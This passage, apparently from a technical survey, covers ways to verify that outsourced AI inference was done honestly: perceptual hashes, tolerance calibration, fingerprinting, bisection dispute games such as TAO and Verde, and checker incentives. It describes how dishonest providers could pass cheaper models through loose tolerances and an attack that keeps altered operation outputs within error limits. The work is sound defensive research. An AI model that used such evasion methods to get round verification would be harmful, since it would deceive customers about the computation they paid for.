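For pHash, allowing one wrong bit made almost no difference, but allowing two helped a lot. This is probably because common software divides the values at their median, so half the bits are always 1 and two hashes can only differ in an even number of places. The honestly regenerated pictures that differed most from the committed ones were 5 bits away, and some of the differences were visible, including the lettering in one picture and the colour of a fire engine in another.

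About 0.85 billion of the paper's claimed billion hash comparisons come from a second test. The researchers generated 1,300 pictures per prompt with different seeds and compared every pair that shared a prompt. Fewer than 0.0267% of pairs had average hashes within two bits of each other. A provider that skips the job and sends a different picture of the same subject will therefore almost certainly fail.

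That test doesn't cover a provider that uses the right prompt and seed on a quantized model, which often gives nearly the same composition. An average hash usually has 8 by 8 cells, so each cell covers 128 by 128 pixels of the lighthouse picture, and the lamp could disappear without changing any bit of the hash.

### What a majority of verifiers adds

*Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim, 2024) used perceptual hashes in a system meant to keep prompts private. The customer's machine ran the first and last layers of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and outside servers ran the layers in between. Three servers did the same work, and the customer's machine compared hashes of their results. Hashes from honest servers were identical 97.32% of the time. This figure is for values passed between layers, not for finished images.

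If each verifier gets the correct hash with probability *p*, at least two out of three get it with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

The first term covers the case where all three are correct, and the second covers the three ways exactly one can be wrong. With *p* = 0.9732, the sum is 0.9217 + 0.0761 = 0.9979, which matches the paper's 99.79%. For five verifiers, the same method gives 99.98%, but the paper prints 99.815%, apparently omitting a 9.

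Kim and colleagues report 99.89% for three verifiers in their summary but 99.843% in the text. The formula gives almost exactly these values for *p* = 98.1% and 97.7%, the average-hash results for two of their adapted models with a tolerance of two bits.

These figures measure how often honest verifiers reach the right hash, not how often they catch cheating, and each applies to a single comparison. Stable Diffusion 3 ran for 28 steps in Shrestha and colleagues' tests. If 97.32% is the match rate at each step and the votes fail independently, about 6% of images would have at least one failed vote.

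The formula assumes that verifiers err independently, but often they don't. Three verifiers with the same GPU model, software and batch size normally compute identical bits, so their three votes are effectively one. The failure rate is then 2.68% instead of 0.21%. If the provider's GPU is of a different type, all three may reject a correct picture.

Varied hardware doesn't make a majority vote reliable if some pictures are harder to hash consistently than others. Suppose 5.36% of pictures have a bit so close to its boundary that each verifier has an even chance of matching the provider's hash, while all other pictures always match. The average match rate is 97.32%, but a majority vote also fails on half of the hard pictures, so the failure rate is 2.68% with either three verifiers or 101. The totals in the two papers don't show how the mismatches were spread over prompts. Shrestha and colleagues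 used three types of GPU, which reduces the problem of shared hardware but not the problem of hard pictures. Accepting hashes that differ by a bit or two, as Kim and colleagues did, helps with both problems.

These match rates come from older models and may not hold for newer ones. Conde and colleagues didn't use perceptual hashes, but they found that Janus-Pro-7B's pictures changed so much between GPU types that many of the hash bits would probably flip. For text, the later TOPLOC method from Ong and colleagues is also a locality-sensitive hash.

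### Why a cheaper model can pass

Perceptual measures such as LPIPS are useful for judging compression and restoration, where a difference that nobody notices doesn't matter. But a dishonest provider wants to save money in ways that nobody notices, so a good perceptual measure will tend to show only a small difference when the provider has cheated. Developers also often use these measures to check that a faster version of a model still gives similar pictures, so the cheaper model may have been chosen for its good score.

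Differences between honest runs on different GPU types make this worse. If a verifier set the LPIPS tolerance at 0.15 to allow for FLUX 3 Klein's average difference between GPU types, it would also accept a quantized copy whose images differed from the originals by 0.10. The verifier should therefore choose the measure that best separates honest runs from cheaper ones, even if it matches human judgement poorly. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Shrestha and colleagues reports a test of this kind with a quantized model.

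### Sound

The equivalent of pixel error for a recording is the difference between the two waveforms, often given as a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Σ *x*² / Σ (*x* − *y*)²),

where *x* and *y* are the samples of the two recordings. This measure is very sensitive to volume and timing. Turning the volume up by 1.6 dB multiplies every sample by 1.2 and gives an SNR of only 13.9 dB. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by half a millisecond turns every peak into a trough, which gives −6 dB, although the two tones sound the same.

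Spectral measures avoid this by cutting the recording into short frames and comparing the energy in each frequency band. A mel spectrogram spaces these bands to follow human pitch perception. *Antalia-2 Mini* (Saygili, Kaplaner et al., 2026) describes a Turkish speech model that uses 128 such bands, with a new frame every 10.7 milliseconds. Such a spectrogram doesn't record the exact position of each wave within its cycle, so a tiny delay barely changes it, but it can miss faults in how the waves line up. It can also miss differences within a band.

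A comparison based only on the words is much weaker. Saygili and colleagues used a speech recognizer to transcribe their model's audio and counted the wrong words. The model has 7.6 million parameters and learned from one about 300 times larger, but their error rates on 495 sentences did not differ by a statistically significant amount. However, the researchers had tuned their model on those sentences and ran the larger one only once. The larger model also scored higher on an automatic estimate of sound quality.

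Cutting the small model's generation steps from eight to four raised its word error rate only from 0.97% to 1.17%. That would save a provider about 42% of the model's operations. The recognizer and the quality estimate also receive nothing above 8 kHz, while the model's audio can contain frequencies up to 24 kHz. A provider could therefore damage the upper two-thirds of the range without affecting either score.

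People may not notice skipped computation either. In *Hearing's Blind Spots* (2026), one of the experimenters listened informally to two speech models that skipped part of their computation. At one setting, the listener heard no difference from the full version of either model, but PESQ, an automatic quality score with a maximum of about 4.5, fell to 3.06 for one and 1.80 for the other. One person's impressions are weak evidence, but PESQ was clearly more sensitive than the listener in this test.

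There is little evidence on how much honest re-runs of audio models differ. Saygili and colleagues state that the same text, seed and settings give the same audio on one software stack, but this does not establish how much the audio changes on another. Their two public releases have identical weights, but the newer one adds an equalizer, a filter for harsh "s" sounds and a volume limiter. A verifier using the wrong release would get a different waveform and spectrum from the same network.

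### Video

The simplest way to compare two videos is to apply an image comparison measure to each pair of corresponding frames and average the results. If 119 frames of a five-second clip have an SSIM of 0.99 and one ruined frame scores 0, the average is still 0.98, so the verifier should also check the lowest score. Frame-by-frame scores can also miss flicker. If one clip's frames alternate between slightly too bright and slightly too dark, each frame scores well but the clip visibly flickers. A temporal measure detects this by comparing how each clip changes from one frame to the next.

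A verifier that checks only some of a video's frames can miss large changes to the rest. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs*, studied a detector of AI-generated video that examines motion using eight frames per second. They reduced real clips from 24 frames per second to eight, then repeated frames to keep the files at 24. The detector's AUC for telling real clips from generated ones barely changed, from 0.845 to 0.846, because it happened to sample each distinct frame once. With three distinct frames per second, the AUC rose to 0.988. The detector wasn't built to check re-runs, but a verifier that samples eight frames per second could have the same weakness, which would let a provider generate a third of the frames and show each one three times.

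Mei and colleagues also tried to repeat videos from six commercial models. They sent identical requests with the same seed about three hours apart through the reseller OpenRouter. They set the pass mark in advance at an SSIM of 0.90. None of the 18 pairs passed. The best scored 0.876, and the worst pair for each model scored between 0.21 and 0.47. The results don't show whether the seed didn't fix the output or the model changed between requests, and the researchers didn't try the vendors' own services. A customer using these models through OpenRouter couldn't produce a reference clip by repeating the request, but the test doesn't show how closely a controlled re-run would match.

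The same group built a video hash to catch providers that sell a stored clip twice. It combines 63 bits from the middle frame with 64 bits from each of up to 17 frames. Two clips match if no more than 5% of the bits differ and the SSIM of small versions of the clips is at least 0.90. The hash caught 116 of 120 copies that were unedited, recompressed, shrunk or recoloured, but missed most of those that were cropped, trimmed or mirrored.

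### When nobody outside can re-run the model

If a company keeps its weights secret, the verifier can only test whether the outputs look like the claimed model's.

Zhao and colleagues, whose method uses prompts on the border between two concepts, need the model's owner to prepare the prompt. A program adds eight tokens to an ordinary prompt and adjusts them until the picture no longer shows the original subject. It then searches between the last version that kept the subject and the first that lost it, and adjusts the tokens again to land near the border. A customer generates ten pictures from the finished prompt, and another AI model judges what share *r* has lost the subject. The consistency score is

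*C* = |2*r* − 1|,

which is 0 for an even split and 1 if all ten agree. The service passes if its score is no higher than the one the owner measured.

The method had an average accuracy of 0.96 on five open models. It made no mistakes on four of them, but scored 0.80 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it accepted a wrong model. These scores fit five decisions per model, so 0.96 probably means 24 correct decisions out of 25. The method rejected no genuine model, but its rule tolerates little random variation. If a genuine service's pictures lose the subject half the time and the owner measured a five-five split, the service would reproduce that split only 25% of the time.

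Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, look for prompts that give almost the same picture with every seed. This can happen when a model has memorized a training image, and the prompts that cause it differ between models. The tester generates four pictures from each of four such prompts, and a statistical test checks whether the pictures are more alike than those from ordinary prompts. These 16 pictures were enough to distinguish Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 2.1, the only two models tested that used a text prompt alone.

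The method is meant to help owners prove that somebody copied their model, so it has to recognize altered copies. It still recognized both models after the researchers reduced the weights to 4 bits or removed the smallest 30% of them. It also recognized Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a relative of 1.4. This tolerance is a serious weakness for a customer, because a provider that secretly runs a 4-bit copy would pass.

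*FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) comes closer to what a customer needs. Its detector is trained on 100,000 pictures made by the genuine model and can then assess a single new picture without the prompt or seed. The detector's first layer compares each pixel with a prediction from its neighbours, which removes most of the visible content and leaves faint traces of how the model works. The table shows how often the detector caught a change while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine pictures.

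| Change | Caught |
|---|---|
| Another version of Stable Diffusion, average | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4 | 85.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 6-bit weights | 86.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 4-bit weights | 98.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 10 steps instead of 20 | 80.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 5 steps instead of 20 | 98.3% |

Yao and Juarez left out 8-bit weights because many services use them by default. When they removed the special constraint on the first layer, detection of other models in a pool of mostly diffusion models fell from 99.5% to 8.0%. The useful evidence therefore seems to be in details that a perceptual measure would largely ignore.

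The detector has to learn from a provider that is honest at the start, and it can't tell cheating from a harmless change such as new image compression. With false alarms limited to 0.1% of genuine pictures, it detects 62.4% of version swaps from one picture and 98.3% from the average of five.

It is also vulnerable to an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker fooled it in at most 0.67% of cases when the altered picture had to stay within an LPIPS of 0.05 of the original, and in 77.6% of cases without that limit. A provider could probably exceed the limit without complaints, since honestly generated FLUX 3 Klein pictures differ by more than that between GPU types.

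Mei and colleagues trained classifiers to tell closed video models apart by their pixels, after recompressing every clip in the same way. The best type of classifier separated clips from different companies with a median AUC of 0.929, but the classifiers could hardly tell Wan 3.0 from the more expensive Wan 3.0 Prime (AUC 0.51–0.55). The two products may look alike, or the reseller that supplied the labels may have sent the same model for both.

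Even a good classifier would be expensive to calibrate. Suppose an auditor checks 30 clips, wants a 95% chance of catching a provider that swaps 10% of its clips, and accepts a 1% risk of accusing an honest provider. Mei and colleagues calculate that the auditor must accuse the provider if even one clip is flagged, so the classifier may flag no more than 0.0335% of honest clips. Confirming that rate takes 8,943 honest clips with no false alarms, which would cost roughly $1,200 to $10,400 per model.

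Some vendors sign their files, which allows a firmer check. Of the 19 video models in the survey, only BytePlus's Seedance models had signatures that let the researchers verify which product tier the vendor claimed to have used. All 187 genuine clips in the main check passed, and the check caught all 100 substitutions of an unaltered clip from a cheaper tier. Recompressing a file removed the signature, so a customer needs the original file. The signature covers only the vendor's claim about the tier, so a vendor that secretly ran fewer steps or a quantized copy could still sign the result.

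## Setting the tolerance and settling disputes

A verifier that can re-run a job still has to decide how large a difference to accept. It can calibrate this tolerance by measuring how much correct runs differ from each other and setting it just outside that range.

### Calibrating on correct runs

Karvonen and colleagues treat verification as a hypothesis test. The verifier assumes that the provider followed the agreed setup and that its output differs from the re-run only because of harmless numerical noise. The verifier rejects that assumption if the score exceeds a threshold, which it sets using correct outputs from hardware it trusts.

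For the lighthouse model, a verifier could take 999 typical prompts, run each on a randomly chosen permitted combination of GPU, software and batch size, and measure the distance between the resulting picture and the one from its own re-run. If it sets the tolerance at the largest of these distances, the next correct picture fails with probability 1/1,000, because each of the 1,000 distances, including the new picture's, is equally likely to be the largest. Setting the tolerance at the tenth largest raises the false-rejection rate to 1%.

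This only works if later jobs resemble the calibration jobs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a scheme for checking training, therefore requires a new calibration for every new GPU family and a new test after changes to the GPU's software. It also estimates false rejections only on the one training run kept out of the calibration, because a threshold looks better than it is when tested on the data used to set it.

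*VeriLLM* shows the trade between false rejections and false acceptances by varying the limit on one of its four measures while holding the other three fixed:

| Limit | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.2% | 0.03% |
| 0.03 | 2.3% | 0.08% |
| 0.05 (chosen) | 1.9% | 0.15% |
| 0.10 | 1.4% | 0.41% |

With a false-rejection rate of 1.9%, an honest provider would fail about six checks in an audit of 300 jobs, so a single failure doesn't prove cheating. Suppose the verifier accuses a provider only after 13 failures. If failures are independent, an honest provider would reach that number about 0.5% of the time, and a provider that cheats on 1% of its jobs would reach it only about 10% of the time. If correct outputs never failed, the verifier could accuse a provider after one failure, and the same 300 checks would catch the cheating provider 95% of the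 time.

It is better to respond to a failure with a second test. The verifier can repeat the job on the type of GPU named in the record, with the same software and batch size. Under those conditions, a correct result should normally match bit for bit.

### What one more type of GPU costs

Each new type of machine an agreement allows can increase the differences between honest results. Going by Cankaya's distances for Qwen2.5-7B, a verifier with an A100 could demand an exact match if the agreement allowed only A100s. Allowing L40S cards would require a tolerance of at least 0.450, and allowing H100s would require at least 0.526.

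The wider tolerance applies to every provider, including one that still runs A100s. That provider has zero error when it runs the model honestly, so it can use the whole 0.526 to hide a deliberate change. This can be enough to hide a change that brings a real saving, such as the 8-bit cache whose average score matched that of correct A100 runs in Karvonen and colleagues' tests.

Setting a separate tolerance for each pair of GPU types helps, but a provider could then name the GPU type with the widest tolerance. *EigenAI* (2026) avoids the problem by allowing only one GPU architecture per request and naming it in the receipt.

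Some number formats can leave no usable threshold. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes attacks that make small, carefully chosen changes to a model's internal values. In BF16, these changes were within or near the normal error between honest runs, so any threshold that caught them would also reject too many correct runs. The paper recommends FP32 as the minimum precision for checking outputs. According to the paper, a provider rarely has time to compute such a change before the customer expects an answer, but this doesn't guarantee security. A provider generating a long video would have more time.

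A tolerance wider than necessary also exposes more queries to tampering. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compared stored search codes, a guard width of 10^−5, about three times what correct runs needed, raised the share of exposed queries from at most 0.16% to 0.41%. The margin law gives the corresponding figure for tolerances on angles.

### Alimoğlu's experiment

A single tolerance must be loose enough for the most variable job, so it is too loose for the others. Alimoğlu measured this effect for a service whose answers vary from run to run.

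The test pipeline used questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A Claude model wrote an answer, a search step used embeddings to retrieve from ten paragraphs, and a final step fetched a random number from a website. The threshold experiments used the model's answers. To compare two answers, Alimoğlu converted each to a vector with MiniLM and defined the distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the vectors.

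For calibration, the model answered each of 30 questions three times. Pairs of answers to the same question represented correct reproductions, and pairs of answers to different questions represented tampered ones. A threshold of 0.608 separated the two groups best on half of the questions. On the other half, it accepted 44 of 45 correct pairs and rejected 104 of 105 mismatched ones.

These results are weaker than they look because the 45 correct pairs came from only 15 questions. One of those questions produced a false rejection, so the rate per question is 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2% to 29.8%. Answers to different questions are also easy to tell apart, and a dishonest provider is unlikely to send an answer to the wrong question.

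In the challenge procedure, the verifier runs the job *k* times and measures the distance from the committed answer to each new answer. It accepts the committed answer if the median distance is at most 0.608. Using the median prevents one unusual re-run from deciding the result. The table shows how often the procedure reached the right verdict, which is acceptance in the first row and rejection in the others. The last column uses the alternative rule explained below.

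| Committed answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | Own threshold, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 15/15 | 15/15 | 15/15 | 15/15 |
| Copied from another question | 14/14 | 14/14 | 14/14 | 13/14 |
| Invented, for the right question | 3/29 | 3/29 | 2/29 | 19/29 |
| Invented, and chosen to be close to a re-run | 3/15 | 2/15 | 2/15 | 8/15 |
| Invented, and chosen to beat the alternative rule | 0/15 | 0/15 | 0/15 | 11/15 |

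With five re-runs, the fixed threshold accepted 27 of 29 confident wrong answers to the right question. One reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles, yet its embedding was only 0.115 from that of a correct re-run. The embedding mostly reflects a text's topic, and both answers described the same battles.

### Why more re-runs don't repair a loose threshold

More re-runs give a better estimate of the distance between the committed answer and a typical correct one, but they don't change that distance, so they can make the verifier more likely to accept an invented answer. Suppose 90% of possible re-runs fall within the threshold distance of an invented answer. The median distance over *k* re-runs is within the threshold if more than half of the distances are, so the verifier accepts the answer with probability 90% at *k* = 1, 97.2% at *k* = 3 and 99.1% at *k* = 5.

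Extra re-runs do help against an answer that fewer than half of re-runs would accept. If only 40% of re-runs are close enough, the chance of acceptance falls from 40% with one re-run to 35.2% with a majority vote of three and 31.7% with five. None of Alimoğlu's attacks produced such an answer.

Honest answers in the experiment were typically only 0.088 apart, about a seventh of the permitted distance. Alimoğlu therefore tried computing a new threshold for each committed answer from the re-runs themselves. With *D* as the set of distances between every pair of re-runs, μ as their mean and σ as their standard deviation, the verifier accepts if

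median distance from the committed answer ≤ μ(*D*) + σ(*D*).

For example, if three re-runs are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 apart, the mean is 0.08, the standard deviation is 0.016 and the threshold is 0.096. An invented answer at a distance of 0.20 would fail at this threshold but pass at a threshold of 0.608.

This rule caught 19 of the 29 invented answers and rejected none of the 15 honest ones. Part of the improvement comes from the rule being stricter. But the strictest fixed threshold that accepted every honest answer, 0.437, caught only 9 of the 29, even though Alimoğlu picked it after seeing the results.

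The number of re-runs matters under the new rule, because three re-runs give only three distances from which to estimate the spread. The rule rejected 3 of 15 honest answers at *k* = 3, 2 at *k* = 4, and none at *k* = 5. With so few honest trials, the result at *k* = 5 doesn't establish that the false-rejection rate is low.

An attacker who knows the rule can also run the model and choose the invented answer that seems safest. But the attacker can't know the exact threshold, because the verifier sets it from re-runs made after the commitment. The rule caught 11 of 15 such answers. When Alimoğlu left out five cases in which the attacker could clearly foresee failure, and so might not have tried, the rule caught 6 of the remaining 10.

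Alimoğlu evaluated the rule on the experiment's data but hasn't built it into the deployed protocol. Two verifiers with different re-runs can also disagree about an answer near the threshold, and the protocol has no way to decide which is right.

### What carries over to pictures and sound

These detection rates were measured only on text outputs, compared through embeddings, so they aren't evidence about detection rates for pictures, sound or video. The argument about re-runs still applies to those outputs, because it depends only on the distances and the threshold. If a 4-bit model's picture is usually within the tolerance, more re-runs will only confirm that.

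The per-execution rule needs changing for media generated with a fixed seed. Repeated runs on one machine usually give identical pictures, so the distances in *D* and the resulting threshold are all zero. The verifier would then reject every correct picture from a type of GPU that rounds differently. To avoid this, the verifier would have to re-run the job on several of the permitted machines, so that *D* included the differences the agreement allows.

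A separate tolerance for each job could be worthwhile because some prompts are far more sensitive than others, as in Conde and colleagues' batch comparison. The tolerance could then be strict for stable prompts. But five re-runs take five times the computation, and a sensitive prompt would still get a very loose tolerance.

### Error limits for single operations

Another way to tighten the check is to apply it to one operation at a time, before differences build up. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) do this in *TAO*, the latest version of their challenge system, for matrix multiplications, convolutions and a model's other operations. The four models they tested have between 1,000 and 5,000 operations each.

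They use two kinds of limit. Theoretical limits come from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. If *u* is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2^−24 in FP32, then the error in a sum of *n* numbers is at most

γ · (|*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ|), where γ = (*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*).

For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.00024, which allows for every rounding error pointing in the same direction. Errors usually cancel in part, so Yao and colleagues also use a probabilistic version, in which γ is roughly 4*u*√(*n* − 1), or 0.000015 in this example. This bound holds with at least 99.93% probability if the rounding errors are independent and average zero, which real kernels don't guarantee.

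The other limits come from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of NVIDIA GPU and compared every operation's output between each pair of GPUs. For each operation, they recorded the error at each percentile from the 1st to the 100th, kept the highest value for each, and tripled it as a safety margin. A provider's errors must stay below the limit at every percentile, so the provider can't make thousands of errors as large as the largest one from an honest run.

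The measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits for the two language models tested, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, the measured errors and the theoretical limits were both around 0.00001.

### Attacks within the limits

To test the limits, Yao and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the model and let it alter the outputs of the model's operations. The attacker calculated which small changes would favour a chosen wrong answer, applied them, and cut back any that exceeded the limits. It repeated this until the model's answer changed or progress stopped. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, with ranges covering target answers that were originally closer to or further from the top answer.

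| Model | Measured limits | Probabilistic limits | Worst-case limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |

The measured limits withstood the attack even when the researchers tripled them. The paper's summary gives 2.4% as the attacker's highest success rate against the theoretical limits, but that figure is for the probabilistic version. Under the worst-case limits, the only ones that always hold, the attacker could change more than half of BERT-large's answers in the easiest group.

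None of 1,000 honest inputs triggered a false dispute under the measured limits, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. All the tests used FP32 with the faster TF32 mode turned off. Many services run in BF16, where results from honest runs differ much more, so these tests don't show that the method would work for those services.

Yao and colleagues didn't attack Stable Diffusion v1-5, the only image generator in the study. Their attack has no direct equivalent for images because it succeeds only if the top class or the next token changes, and an image can get gradually worse without any such discrete change.

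### Finding the faulty operation

Checking every operation of every job would take as much computation as running the model again, so Yao and colleagues do it only after someone has re-run a job, found a difference beyond the limits and put down a deposit to challenge the result.

Suppose the disputed job has 1,024 operations in a fixed order. The provider and the challenger agree on the input but not on the final output, because the provider altered operation 700. They compare their values in the middle of the disputed stretch. If those agree, the fault lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first:

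| Round | Compare after operation | Result | Remaining operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Agree | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Differ | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Agree | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Differ | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Agree | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Agree | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Agree | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Differ | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Agree | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Agree | 700 |

Ten rounds are enough because 2^10 is 1,024. The two sides now agree on the input to operation 700 and disagree only about its output, so a judge needs to run only that operation.

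If correct values were always identical, the parties could do this search with hashes alone. *Game of Coding* (2026) illustrates this with a job of four functions. Each side builds a Merkle tree over its intermediate results and reveals the two hashes below the root, and the search continues under the first hash that differs. With rounding differences, nearly all the hashes would differ from the start. In TAO, the challenger therefore recomputes each part and finds the first one whose output differs by more than the measured limits allow. A party that misses a deadline loses the round.

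The provider can also divide the operations into more than two parts. For BERT-large, this reduced the number of rounds from about 11 with two parts to about three with 12 or more. With two parts, the costs were:

| Model | Rounds | Challenger's computation, relative to one run of the model |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 11 | 0.50–1.06 |
| ResNet-152 | 11 | 0.51–1.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0.46–1.00 |
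| Stable Diffusion v1-5 | 12 | 0.39–1.24 |

The challenger recomputes half of the run, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, which adds up to about one full run in addition to the re-run that revealed the difference.

The Stable Diffusion figures appear to cover a single pass through the network. For a whole image, Yao and colleagues suggest finding the first disputed denoising step and then searching within it. This would add six rounds for 50 steps, but they did not test it.

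When one operation is left, the challenger can ask for a proof that the provider's result is within the theoretical limits. If it isn't, the provider loses. If the result is within those limits but outside the measured ones, a committee re-runs the operation and votes. The 0% success rate for attacks therefore depends on most of the committee being honest.

With tolerances, a provider could also shift every operation by slightly less than its limit, so that the final output is wrong but every operation is within tolerance. Exact comparison doesn't have this problem, because if two runs end differently, at least one operation must have produced different outputs from the same input. The attacks above suggest that such shifts wouldn't work within one pass, because the attacker could change many operations at once and still failed. In a diffusion model, however, the shifts could grow over another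 49 passes.

### Verde's referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) replaces the committee with a referee who needs little computing power. The customer gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if their digests match. If the digests differ, the providers take the dispute to the referee, who may be the customer.

Verde was designed mainly for training, but Arun and colleagues say it extends directly to running a model. The providers first compare digests of saved states to find the step where they diverged. Because digests are short, the providers send many at once rather than bisecting. They then compare digests for each operation within that step.

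At the first operation where they differ, the referee checks what differs:

- If the providers ran different operations, the referee looks up which one belongs to the agreed model.
- If their inputs differ, the referee traces the input to its source. An input from the committed starting state needs a Merkle proof, and any other input must match the output of an earlier operation on which both providers agree.
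- If only their outputs differ, the referee runs that operation and sees who is right.

An honest provider always wins such a dispute, however many dishonest ones oppose it. If every provider is dishonest, the referee can expose all but one and will accept the remaining wrong answer. If they all submit the same wrong answer, there is no dispute. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they rented machines in the same data centre.

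The guarantee also requires every honest party, including the referee, to produce identical bits. Otherwise, two honest providers with different GPUs might diverge at the first matrix multiplication, and the referee would rule against one or both for rounding differently. Verde therefore includes a library of reproducible operations. TAO allows ordinary kernels but needs measured limits on numerical differences and sometimes a vote to settle a dispute.

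Verde has someone check every job, which at least doubles the computation even when everyone is honest. TAO needs only one run for an undisputed job, but the job's safety depends on whether anyone chooses to do a second run.

### Who pays for the checks

If nobody challenges an output in time, the provider gets paid whether or not the output is correct. *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) points out that blockchain systems of this kind need only one honest checker. But that checker has to keep re-running other people's jobs, nearly all of which will have correct outputs.

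*opML* (2024), another challenge system for AI models, works out when this is worthwhile. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *R* the reward for exposing a wrong output, *L* the checker's loss if a wrong output stands, and *p* the probability that the output is wrong. Checking pays only if *p*(*R* + *L*) is greater than *c*, or

*p* > *c* / (*R* + *L*).

If a re-run costs 5 cents and *R* + *L* is $50, a rational checker stops checking once fewer than one output in 1,000 is wrong. The provider can then cheat at a slightly lower rate without being caught. Raising the reward lowers the rate at which the provider can cheat safely, but not to zero. *It Takes Two* (2024) states the general result, known as the verifier's dilemma, that any fixed reward for catching cheating eventually fails to cover the cost of checking as cheating becomes rarer.

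Yao and colleagues address this by adding random audits, which customers finance through their fees. The provider also puts down a deposit and loses part of it if a check goes against it. Cheating to save money doesn't pay if the penalty is larger than

saving per job / (*d* − ε),

where *d* is the probability of catching and penalizing a wrong output and ε is the probability of penalizing a correct one. If a cheaper model saves 3 cents per picture, *d* is 5% and ε is negligible, the penalty must exceed 60 cents. As ε approaches *d*, the necessary penalty grows without limit, so false rejections weaken deterrence as well as harming honest providers.

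Voluntary challenges probably add less protection than this scheme suggests. Yao and colleagues calculate the reward that makes it profitable to challenge a provider who has cheated, but a volunteer doesn't know in advance which outputs are wrong and also has to pay for all the re-runs that find nothing. If a re-run costs 5 cents and one output in 1,000 is wrong, finding a wrong output costs $50 on average. When cheating is rare, the audits therefore have to catch most of it.

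The scheme also rests on an optimistic assumption about targeted tampering, that finding a change small enough to escape detection costs the provider far more than it earns from the job. That may be true if the provider earns only the customer's fee, but a third party might also pay for a single altered output.

Some blockchain systems pay for checking even when nobody cheats. According to *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022), Arbitrum introduced challenges that penalize inattentive checkers, and Truebit makes participants occasionally post deliberate errors for checkers to find. *One Node, Two Roles* warns that if a system pays registered checkers, one operator may register many identities but do the work only once.

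An auditor of image models could plant errors too, such as pictures from a 4-bit copy of the model. This would also measure how often the check accepts a wrong picture, which calibration on correct runs can't show. It wouldn't make checking cheaper, though. If 1% of the pictures are planted and each re-run costs 5 cents, the reward for finding one has to be at least $5, which averages 5 cents per picture checked, as much as the re-run itself.

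## Making the re-run identical to the last bit

A verifier needs a tolerance only because correct runs differ. If the provider and the verifier compute the same bits, the verifier can hash its own result and compare two 32-byte digests. A provider that quantizes part of the model or rotates a vector by a hundredth of a degree will then almost certainly fail the check, even if nobody could notice the effect. The verifier can also act on a single mismatch, which in the earlier example with 300 checks raised the chance of exposing a provider that cheats on 1% of its jobs from about 10% to 95%.

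The digest should cover numbers from before any final rounding, because slightly different logits usually give the same token and slightly different latents can give the same pixels. Cankaya suggests hashing one value from deep in the model, such as the last layer's hidden state at the end of a long text, which depends on nearly everything computed before it. This hash can still miss small differences. Islam and colleagues found that rounding erased most very small changes to a model's input before they reached the final vector. For a diffusion model, the final latent could serve the same purpose.

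Exact comparison also prevents a provider from hiding information in the numerical noise that a tolerance permits, a risk Cankaya warns about.

### The same type of GPU on both sides

The simplest method keeps the ordinary software and records the conditions of each run. When those conditions stayed the same, the language models in Cankaya's tests gave results identical to the last bit, and so did the six image models that Conde and colleagues tested. The provider loses almost no speed, but the verifier has to recreate all the conditions, including the batch size at every pass through the model. If a server processes one customer's prompt in the same pass as it generates another's answer, the record must also list which request was at which stage and how long each text was.

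The verifier can fill the rest of the batch with dummy text, or re-run the whole original batch and check every answer in it. Re-running the whole batch gives more checks for the same computation, but those checks may not be independent. Cankaya counts 50 batches of 64 answers as 3,200 checks, which have a 96% chance of finding a false record if 0.1% of records are false. That assumes the false records are scattered at random. If the provider instead runs 0.1% of its batches entirely on a cheaper model, the verifier has only 50 independent chances to find one, and the probability drops to about 5%.

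**Batch-invariant kernels** add numbers in the same order at every batch size, so the batch size does not affect the result. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang now offer them.

Cankaya and Cooper and colleagues both put the performance loss from the original Thinking Machines Lab kernels at about 20%. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured larger losses with Llama 3.1 8B on an H100. For one common matrix shape, the batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations a second, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's library. Across eight workloads, turning on SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24–36%.

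The loss can be worse when only one request needs a repeatable answer. SGLang generated 931 tokens a second with 11 ordinary requests in a batch. When one of the 11 required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

Batch invariance also has a drawback for inspectors who want to know how much work a machine was doing. If the batch size doesn't affect the output, they can't use the output to detect a false statement about the batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on the batch size, so that inspectors can check it.

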